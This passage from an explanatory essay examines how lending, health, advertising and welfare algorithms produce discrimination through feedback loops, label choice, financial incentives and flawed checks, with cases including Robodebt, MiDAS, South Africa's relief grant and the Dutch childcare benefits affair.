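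If the lender retrains its model on these results, the model will predict a default rate of 12.7%, and the lender will lower the interest rate to 20.3%. Defaults then fall to 11.5%, and the error almost disappears after several more rounds because each error causes a smaller one in the next. If defaults responded more strongly to the interest rate, the error would grow instead. It could also last longer if the extra defaults stayed on people's credit files and led other lenders to charge them more.

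The loop is more persistent when the groups actually differ in risk. If A's risk were 12% at the lower rate and B's were 10%, repeated retraining would bring A's risk to about 14.4% while B's stayed at 10%. The gap would grow from 2 points to 4.4. The lender's predictions would be accurate, and it would have no financial reason to change anything, even though its own prices would cause more than half of the gap.

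### When a loan lowers the borrower's score

Lenders may try to help a group that prejudice or thin credit files have kept from borrowing by lending to it more freely. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can hurt the group instead, because borrowers who default end up with worse credit scores.

In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a score and default removes 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the average change from a loan is:

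75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The bank makes a similar calculation. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only when p is above 80%. At ten times, p must be above 91%.

The bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to raise their score, so every loan the bank expects to profit from should also raise the borrower's score on average. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a bank that only maximises profit will never lower a group's average score. But it will also refuse people whose chance of repayment is between 67% and 80%, who would on average have benefited from a loan.

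Consider a group of 100 applicants and a bank that earns $100 from a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default.

| Applicants | Chance of repayment | Average score change per loan | Bank's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +$50 |
| 30 | 70% | +7.5 | −$50 |
| 50 | 50% | −37.5 | −$150 |

If the bank lends only to the 20 safest applicants, the whole group's average score rises by 10.5 points. The average rises by 12.75 points if the bank lends to the safest 50, but falls by 6 if it lends to everyone. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. It rises as the bank begins to lend more, reaches a peak, and can then fall below zero.

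#### What fairness rules do to scores

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Suppose the bank also lends to a larger group of 1,000 people, 900 of whom have a 90% chance of repaying. Approving another percentage point of these 900 borrowers' group adds ten loans and $500 in profit, while the matching loan required in the smaller group loses at most $150. The bank therefore maximizes its profit by approving 90% of both groups, which lowers the smaller group's average score by 2.25 points.

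If the larger group had only 100 people, 90 of them equally reliable, each percentage point of approvals would earn the bank only $50. The bank would then have no reason to approve more than half of either group, and the first group's score would rise. The same fairness rule can therefore help or harm a group depending on its relative size. Liu and colleagues prove that the risk of harm is greatest when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population.

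They also studied equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay. It is often more cautious than demographic parity, but neither rule is always better. If creditworthiness varies widely within the disadvantaged group, equal opportunity can lead the bank to approve fewer people from that group than it would with no rule.

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, in a population that was 18% Black and 82% White. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and simple profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three rules lowered the average.

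They propose instead limiting how much profit the bank must give up, then choosing the loans that raise the group's average score most. In the table, the bank would lend to the safest 50 applicants if it could accept a loss of $1,500 on the middle 30. The bank would need to predict how loans affect scores, which is harder than counting approvals.

#### Objections to the model

The two-thirds threshold depends on the numbers Liu and colleagues chose. If a default lowered a borrower's credit score by 75 points, a loan would help whenever repayment was more likely than default. If a default lowered it by 300 points, the chance of repayment would have to exceed 80%.

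In the model, a refusal also has no average effect on a person's score. This assumption is doubtful for people with little credit history, who need a loan to build one. If a refusal lowered someone's score by 15 points on average, perhaps by delaying that history, a loan would be better for their score than a refusal whenever the chance of repayment was above 60%. Liu and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for such effects, but they did not use it in their simulation.

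Their model covers only one round of lending. They reason that institutions usually review their systems after a limited time, and that over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the lending policy. But a single round leaves out much of the feedback between loans. Someone whose score rises may get a cheaper loan next time and be more likely to repay it. The model has no interest rates, so it cannot include that benefit or the harm from an expensive first loan.

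An average can also hide serious losses. Among borrowers with a 70% chance of repayment, the average score rises by 7.5 points, but 30 in every 100 lose 150 points each. People also want loans for reasons other than a higher score, such as buying a home or paying for training.

Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because it then starts out lending too little. The results from American mortgages also suggest that some lenders could have approved more people. About 93% of minority borrowers who only just qualified repaid their loans. Loans to such borrowers would raise their credit scores by about 59 points on average, using the score changes in the simulation. This suggests that a modest increase in mortgage lending would be unlikely to cause harm, though it does not show how far banks could lower the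 threshold before harm began.

### Language models and the Earnest settlement

Lenders can now use language models to assess applications. In 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University tested whether language models treat similar applicants alike by giving them real US mortgage applications with randomly assigned races and credit scores. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical White applicants, and charging them higher interest rates. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant to have the same chance of approval. Instructing the main model to make its decisions without bias removed most of the gap in approvals.

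The experiment included each applicant's race, which a lender would normally leave out, though a model might still infer it from a name or address. It also used models that are now well out of date. The result is a reason to test any model before using it for loans, but it does not show how large the gap would be today.

Regulators have already acted against a lender that used more conventional models. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the student loan company Earnest Operations had failed to reduce the risk that its underwriting models would harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants more than others. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the allegations.

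One disputed input was the "cohort default rate", the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. According to the state, Earnest's use of this figure made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. Students often have little credit history, and a college's default rate gives lenders some information that an applicant's own record lacks. But lenders who use it judge applicants partly by the defaults of people they may never have met, and the rate can reflect how much money students' families have.

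Earnest's system also used "knockout rules" to reject applicants automatically, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The state alleged that, until 2023, one of these rules excluded people because of their immigration status. It also alleged that Earnest trained a model on its employees' discretionary decisions and did not test its models for disparate impact.

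The case therefore involved several possible sources of discrimination, including a proxy, human judgments used as training data, and a fixed rule. Public accounts of the settlement do not show how much each contributed. Earnest settled without a court ruling on the allegations. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the agreement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed system for governing its models.

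### US lending law after the federal retreat

For decades Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, as Jaworski and Bernstein (2026) explain in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the effects test and added a sentence stating that ECOA contains no such test, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like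 CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The CFPB rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate impact claims. Federal housing law gives no equivalent protection for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so the change to Regulation B matters more for them.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB. The National Fair Housing Alliance, BLDS, SolasAI and one other organisation filed the first in May 2026. BLDS and SolasAI sell services that help companies find and reduce discrimination in their models, so they have a commercial interest in the effects test. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

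The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second lawsuit on 29 October. According to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, it also challenges new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

The states have responded in different ways:

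- New Jersey adopted a rule in December 2025 confirming that its own discrimination law covers disparate impact.
- New York's financial regulator warned lenders that they must still consider disparate impact under state law, as Culhane, in *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains in Effect*, reports.
- Illinois also moved to preserve or strengthen this form of liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), published by a lenders' trade association.

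New Jersey's rule may be stricter than the federal test it replaces. It lets someone challenge a practice by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, even if that alternative is not "equally effective", and this worries lenders, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025). Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, with a default rate of 5.0%. Another model would approve 59% and 54%, with a default rate of 5.1%. If an alternative had to be equally effective, the lender could reject the second model for its extra defaults. In New Jersey, a claimant could still argue that the lender should have used it.

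### Should lenders be liable without intent?

The disagreement is partly about what Congress wrote. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the CFPB concludes this phrase does not cover the effects of an action. The plaintiffs argue that the law does allow claims based on effects, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor, ECOA lacks the wording courts usually rely on for such claims. The old version of Regulation B supports the plaintiffs, since it stated, based on the law's legislative history, that Congress had intended an effects test.

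Even if the CFPB is right about the text, Congress could still add an effects test, so the policy argument still matters. Supporters of such a test can point out that an applicant who had to prove intent would lose even if the harm came from an ill-chosen input that the lender could remove at no cost. A rule based only on intent may also discourage testing, since a lender that measures a disparity and keeps its model has created evidence that someone could use against it. Under an effects test, a lender could not defend itself by saying it didn't know about the disparity.

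Opponents object that lenders would have to answer for inequality they did not create. A lender did not cause an applicant's thin credit file and may have no better way to judge the risk. According to the executive order, fear of liability also pushes organisations to take race into account so that their results look equal. If lenders respond by trying to equalise approval rates, some of the people they approve could end up worse off, as Liu and colleagues show.

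But an effects test does not require equal approval rates, because a lender can still justify a disparity. The objection is stronger if lenders cannot predict which justifications a court will accept, because they may then think it safest to aim for equal rates.

The usefulness of the effects test depends on what causes the disparity. The test can do little about thin files, since Blattner and Nelson found that retraining the model barely improved accuracy for the groups affected. It may not prevent the unequal gains from machine learning either, because the lender can defend its model by showing that it predicts better. The test is most useful against an input or automatic rule that burdens a group and adds little accuracy, which a lender can only identify by testing for it.

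## When the system is built to earn or save money

An organisation with accurate records can still treat a group worse if it considers its own gains and losses but not those of the people it makes decisions about. A financial incentive causes discrimination if changing what the organisation stands to gain or lose, but not its data, would change how it treats one group compared with another.

An organisation that wants to earn or save money may train its model on a label that measures its own costs or revenue rather than what the public cares about. It may also set the decision threshold to suit its budget. It decides how hard to look for mistakes, and it has little financial reason to look for those that save it money.

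### Two thresholds for the same check

Suppose that checking a benefit claim costs an agency €200 in staff time. If the claim is wrong, the agency recovers €2,000. If the claim is correct, the agency recovers nothing and the claimant loses €3,000, perhaps because the agency stops her payments during the check and she falls behind on her rent. If p is the probability that the claim is wrong, the agency's average gain from a check is:

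2,000p − 200

This is positive when p is above 10%. Adding the blameless claimant's loss changes the sum to:

2,000p − 200 − 3,000(1 − p) = 5,000p − 3,200

This is positive only when p is above 64%. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore check everyone whose risk is between 10% and 64%, even though those checks do more harm than good on average.

The upper threshold depends on how much money a blameless claimant loses because of a check. If that loss were €500 instead of €3,000, the threshold would fall to 28%. If the agency kept paying people during the check and the loss were only €50, the threshold would be about 12%, close to the agency's own. Reducing the harm from each check can therefore help as much as running fewer checks.

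The calculation leaves out the possibility that checks deter fraud, which would be a reason to lower both thresholds. It also leaves out the harm checks can do to people who made honest mistakes, which would be a reason to raise the upper threshold.

### Why noisy records put more people in between

The same two thresholds apply to everyone, but they can still burden one group more if the agency's records on that group are less informative. As with unreliable credit scores, poor records pull each person's estimate towards the group's average. In this example, each group has 1,000 claimants and 200 wrong claims, but the agency has better records on group A.

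| Risk score | Group A | Group B | Does a check pay for the agency? | Does it pay counting the claimant's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 400 | No | No |
| 20% | 0 | 500 | Yes | No |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | Yes | Yes |

The agency checks 200 people in group A and 600 in group B. Of the 800 people with correct claims in each group, it checks 40 in group A and 420 in group B. Without the 500 people in the middle row, it would check fewer people with correct claims in group B than in group A. Checking those 500 earns the agency €100,000 and costs the 400 of them with correct claims a total of €1.2 million.

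The scores are well calibrated in both groups, so retraining the model on the same records would not help. Raising the threshold to 64% would spare the people in the middle row, but the agency would find only 80 of the wrong claims in group B, compared with 160 in group A.

Noisy records have this effect only if the group's average risk lies between the two thresholds. That is plausible for some systems, such as Rotterdam's, where about 21% of a random sample of welfare recipients had broken a rule. But fewer than 4% of the Dutch students in DUO's random samples had misused their grant. With an average that low, noisy records would pull more scores below 10%, and the agency would check fewer people.

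### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use software to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

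The software did not use race. It was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted spending correctly would underestimate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poorer access to transport, less trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

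To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

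| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Because only the label changed, this is unusually clear evidence that the choice of label can create a racial disparity. Doctors did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

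It is less clear that money explains why the developer chose this label. The programme was partly meant to reduce costs, so predicting costs made commercial sense. But non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models. Cost data are easy to obtain from insurance claims, so convenience may have mattered as much as profit.

The developer was also willing to change. It repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In other fields, a better label may cost the organisation more, as when the US tax authority chooses between auditing the most likely errors and the largest ones.

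### Who sees a job advertisement

Social media companies sell advertising space by auction. Each time a user loads a page, the platform adjusts advertisers' bids for how likely that person is to respond, then compares them. Suppose a careers website bids 20 cents for a click from anyone, while a shop bids 30 cents for women and 10 cents for men. If the adjustments are equal, the careers website will win the auctions for men and lose those for women, although neither advertiser wants to keep women from hearing about jobs.

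Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this pattern when they ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They asked the platform to show it to men and women alike, but over 20% more men than women saw it. The gap was especially large in mid-career. Facebook showed the ad 412,457 times to men aged 35 to 44 and 283,596 times to women of the same age.

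Lambrecht and Tucker then tested other explanations. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% versus 0.131%), so the platform had not learned that women were uninterested. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men. The gap was no smaller in countries where women had better access to education and work, which counts against the idea that the platform had learned local prejudices. This last test is fairly weak because World Bank data were missing for many countries.

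Prices were a better explanation. Facebook recommended higher bids for reaching women than men, especially at the ages where women missed out most. This may be because women who click on an advertisement are more likely than men who do to buy something, as they were at one online retailer. The careers website paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, which fits this explanation if its bids were too low to win the more expensive auctions for showing advertisements to women.

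In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the role of money more directly by running identical Facebook ads for the same audience and changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw the ads with the lowest budgets, but less than 45% of those who saw the ads with the highest. An advertiser with little money could therefore reach proportionally fewer women without choosing to.

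The content of an advertisement made a much bigger difference. With identical targeting, an advertisement for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, one for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and one for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. To test whether users' reactions caused such differences, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the two kinds to different audiences, so its software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

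Those predictions help the platform earn money because users respond more to advertisements that interest them. But the predictions may also reproduce stereotypes in the platform's data. The job advertisements therefore involve both a financial incentive and possibly biased data, while the budget experiment isolates the effect of money. The researchers caution that their results apply only to the advertisements they ran. Facebook's system has also changed since then. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, agreed in a settlement with the US Justice Department to reduce such differences in the delivery of housing advertisements.

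Advertisers cannot easily fix the problem themselves. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so they could pay more to reach women. The platform rejected this because federal law prohibits employment advertisements aimed at one sex. Publishing the platform's code would not have helped much either, since a reader would have seen only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs low.

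### What mortgage lenders charge

In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates on American mortgages than other borrowers with equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year. Lenders can normally justify charging one group more for credit if its members are more likely to default. That defence does not apply to the mortgages in this study, because someone other than the lender insures or guarantees them against default.

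An earlier version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), explains the method for loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. The companies charge the lender a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same category therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, and any remaining difference in price must have another cause.

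In the 2019 version, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest when they bought a home, or about $237 a year on a loan of $300,000. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders may charge more to people who are less likely to compare offers, or in areas with few competitors. An algorithm could learn to do this without any information about race, by identifying which customers accept a high price. The researchers did not observe lenders doing this, and they left the mechanism to later research.

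Borrowers can pay a larger upfront fee, known as discount points, in return for a lower interest rate. If groups differ in how many points they buy, a gap in rates can misrepresent the gap in total cost. The researchers report that their results held when they accounted for points.

Automation did not reliably remove the extra charge, and the two versions differ on how much it helped. In the 2019 version, the price gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders that used algorithms than at face-to-face lenders. In the published version, the gap was similar at both kinds of lender for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller at the online lenders only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

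### Robodebt and MiDAS

Ministers often expect government agencies to save money. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The government's 2015 budget counted on large savings from stricter checks on benefit recipients. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

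Averaging income produces false debts for people with irregular work. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaging spreads her income to A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. People in this position had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

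Robodebt shows most clearly what can happen when an organisation has a reason not to look for errors. It did not need machine learning, and its main fault was averaging people's income, not a threshold. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept the scheme going.

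The government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Besides refunding and cancelling debts, it paid A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

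Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system its unemployment agency introduced in 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records, sometimes after spreading earnings evenly over several weeks. It sent people questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat silence as an admission of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

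According to press reports, the fund that received these penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to over $150 million in 2016. The errors therefore brought in money, but this does not show that anyone designed the system to make them. The incentive may have mattered more once the errors had been made, because an agency that collects a penalty has less reason to check whether it was justified. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused. The Dutch fraud team in the childcare benefits affair was under similar pressure because it had to recover its own costs.

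### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month, or about US$23, to people with little or no income. Under rules introduced in 2022, they could apply only online, and automated checks of bank accounts and government databases often decided the result. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant received for someone else.

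The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. The number receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rand. These figures do not measure how many people the checks wrongly excluded, partly because the 2022 rules also lowered the income limit.

In January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional. The legal database SAFLII's editorial notes on the case describe them as barriers that excluded eligible applicants. Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person, gradually increase the grant, and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

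The exclusion in this case may have been deliberate. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that Twala concluded the design had this purpose. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, says he found that the National Treasury had imposed unlawful requirements to limit public spending. If so, the aim was to limit spending rather than to exclude a protected group.

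According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the Treasury replies that Twala mistook the grant for a general programme against poverty and wrongly assumed a budget for about 18 million people rather than 8 to 10 million. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that expanding the grant as he ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

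The cost is a serious objection to the order, but it does not justify refusing people because of a mistaken bank check. A government that can afford to help only half of a group could openly set a lower income limit, which people could then challenge. If it relies on faulty checks instead, it may turn away someone with no income and pay someone who is better off.

The budget also gives the state little reason to find its mistakes. The state saves R4,440 a year for each person it wrongly refuses, while a review that finds the error takes staff time and restores the payment. According to Roberts (2026), the applicants at the appeal hearing cited a 33% error rate in the databases and the rejection of 99% of appeals as a "massive red flag". If the databases were that unreliable, one would expect far more than 1% of appeals to succeed.

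The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people now receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. A permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules.

### Harm to poor people and harm to protected groups

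The health, advertising and mortgage studies compared people by race or sex, and each found a difference that measured need, interest or credit risk did not explain. These differences are evidence of unequal treatment between groups, although a court might accept a justification for some of it. The best-documented findings about Robodebt, MiDAS and the South African grant show that governments wrongly claimed money from people on low incomes or wrongly refused to pay them, but not that one protected group suffered more than another.

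Wrongful debts or refusals may well be more common among some groups of claimants than others. Averaging creates false debts for people with irregular earnings, so it would burden any group that does more casual work. Online-only applications exclude people without phones, internet access or digital skills, which the South African judges asked about. To establish indirect discrimination, a researcher would need to compare rates of wrongful debts or refusals between groups of claimants. Showing that most claimants belong to a disadvantaged group would not be enough, since the system might treat all claimants equally badly.

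The distinction matters in law because equality legislation often does not cover discrimination based on low income. It matters less for deciding whether a system is acceptable. The debts in the Australian case were unlawful no matter who received them, and removing every disparity between groups would not have made them correct.

### Does discrimination cost money?

The economist Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that in a market, employers who discriminate should tend to make less money. He treated prejudice as a taste that an employer pays to satisfy. For example, if two equally good workers each produce goods worth $100 a day, prejudiced employers might pay the one from group A $90 and the one from group B only $80. An unprejudiced employer can hire from group B and earn a daily profit of $20 per worker instead of $10. As such employers grow and compete for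 these workers, group B's wages should rise and the prejudiced firms should lose business.

Mortgage research gives some support to Becker's argument that a lender focused on profit will stop making prejudiced refusals that lose money. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a loan, a lender that refuses a qualified applicant gives up a profit. In the 2019 version of their paper, Bartlett and colleagues found that face-to-face lenders refused Black and Latino applicants about 6% more often than similar applicants from other groups, while online lenders showed no such difference. They called this result preliminary because they had to estimate some of the information used to approve loans. But the online lenders still made a profit by charging Black and Latino borrowers more.

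Becker's argument therefore applies best to prejudice that costs the decision-maker money. It does not apply to statistical discrimination, in which an organisation judges people by their group's average or by a proxy because better information about each person is expensive. Suppose better records could separate the 500 people in group B with a risk score of 20% into 400 with a 5% risk and 100 with an 80% risk. The agency could then check only the 100, and its gain would rise from €100,000 to €140,000. It would pay up to €80 per person for such records. If they cost €100 per person, it would keep checking all 500, although the records would spare 380 blameless people a loss of €3,000 each.

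The argument also assumes that the group facing discrimination is cheaper to deal with, as underpaid workers are, but Lambrecht and Tucker point out that women were more expensive to reach with their advertisement. An advertiser trying to save money therefore reached fewer of them. More competition between advertisers would not necessarily help, because competition for women's attention had raised the price.

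Competition cannot discipline a benefits agency either. A worker can move to a fairer employer, and a borrower can at least look for another lender, but someone whose benefits the state has wrongly stopped cannot claim them elsewhere. That person bears most of the loss, and it never appears in the agency's accounts.

Compensation can make the agency bear that loss. In the example, the agency gains an average of €200 by checking someone with a 20% risk. If more than one in 12 blameless claimants recovered their full €3,000 from the agency, these checks would lose money and the agency would have a financial reason to stop. But compensation has less influence when it comes late. Australia's two settlements with Robodebt's victims came in 2020 and 2025, after the government had budgeted for the savings.

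## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: three causes in one system

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. It used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against applicants and learned from earlier cases. The authority also had a savings target. Prejudice, feedback and money may all have contributed. A harsh repayment rule and the way officials treated parents also contributed, and neither depended on software.

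### A small mistake and a large debt

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim part of their childcare costs from the state. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the benefit covers up to 96% of the bill for low-income families and 33.3% for those with high incomes. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and calculates the final amount later, so some families have to pay money back.

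Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000. A low-income family receives €14,400 and must pay the other €600 itself, but pays only €300. The benefits office could have reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs the family did pay, and reclaimed €288. Instead, it reclaimed the whole €14,400. A high-income family with the same bill would have had to repay only about €5,000, because it had received less. A missing signature could also lead the office to reclaim the whole benefit.

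According to the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the law did not require this "all-or-nothing" approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the benefits office to judge each case individually, and saw room for proportional reductions. He said only that the strict approach was arguable, but the office chose it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it until October 2019. Parliament had also passed the law without a hardship clause. The government had argued that the office needed to work like a machine, and that exceptions would slow it down.

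Parents whom the office accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, €600 a month in the example, or risk losing their car or home. Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later review of a sample found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases.

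A 2016 memo proposed automatically giving the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Amnesty describes this as established practice, but the inquiry could not find out what happened to the proposal.

### The 2013 crackdown

In spring 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The government had already promised to be tougher on fraud, and the case added to the pressure. That summer the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that looked for people who organised benefit fraud. When CAF suspected a childcare provider, the benefits office could stop payments to all the parents who used it before examining any of them individually.

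In early 2014 a senior official told colleagues that about 80% of the parents affected by this approach were in the wrong and 20% were not, but the head of the tax authority accepted it. The official later testified that these figures were assumptions. The office also used the approach in the CAF 11 case, where investigators had concluded that the provider had not committed fraud.

The risk classification model, which the benefits office also introduced in 2013, worked separately. The main source on it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) in July 2020. The model compared new applications and changes with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. As in Rotterdam, the incorrect examples included honest mistakes as well as fraud. The model used several dozen inputs, such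 as the distance between a family's home and its childcare, and gave each application a score between 0 and 1.

Each month, employees received the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could delay payment and ask parents for more evidence, but they could not see why the model had selected a case. An employee who suspected that a score reflected nationality rather than an error in the application therefore had no way to check. The director of the benefits office said the model was meant to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts.

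One input recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Nationality was relevant because foreign citizens need a right to live in the Netherlands to claim the benefit, but it was a poor indicator of who had that right.

| Applicant | Meets the nationality or residence condition? | Did the input raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch citizen, with or without a second nationality | Yes | No |
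| EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Yes |
| EU citizen not registered | No | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen with a valid residence permit | Yes | Yes |
| Non-EU citizen without one | No | Yes |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the office could have combined nationality with registration and residence status, which would have identified ineligible applicants more accurately without raising the scores of foreign citizens who met the condition. Because this alternative existed, the regulator found no objective justification for the input and concluded that it discriminated by nationality. The responsible state secretary endorsed the regulator's conclusions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

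### How the affair came to light

In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to the tax publisher Nextens. After receiving a complaint, the data protection authority asked the tax authority about this. In July 2017 the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

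In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case. Journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking questions, and by June 2019 the state secretary for finance, Snel, knew that officials had treated these parents as potential fraudsters without good evidence. The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

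### What if the model had ignored nationality?

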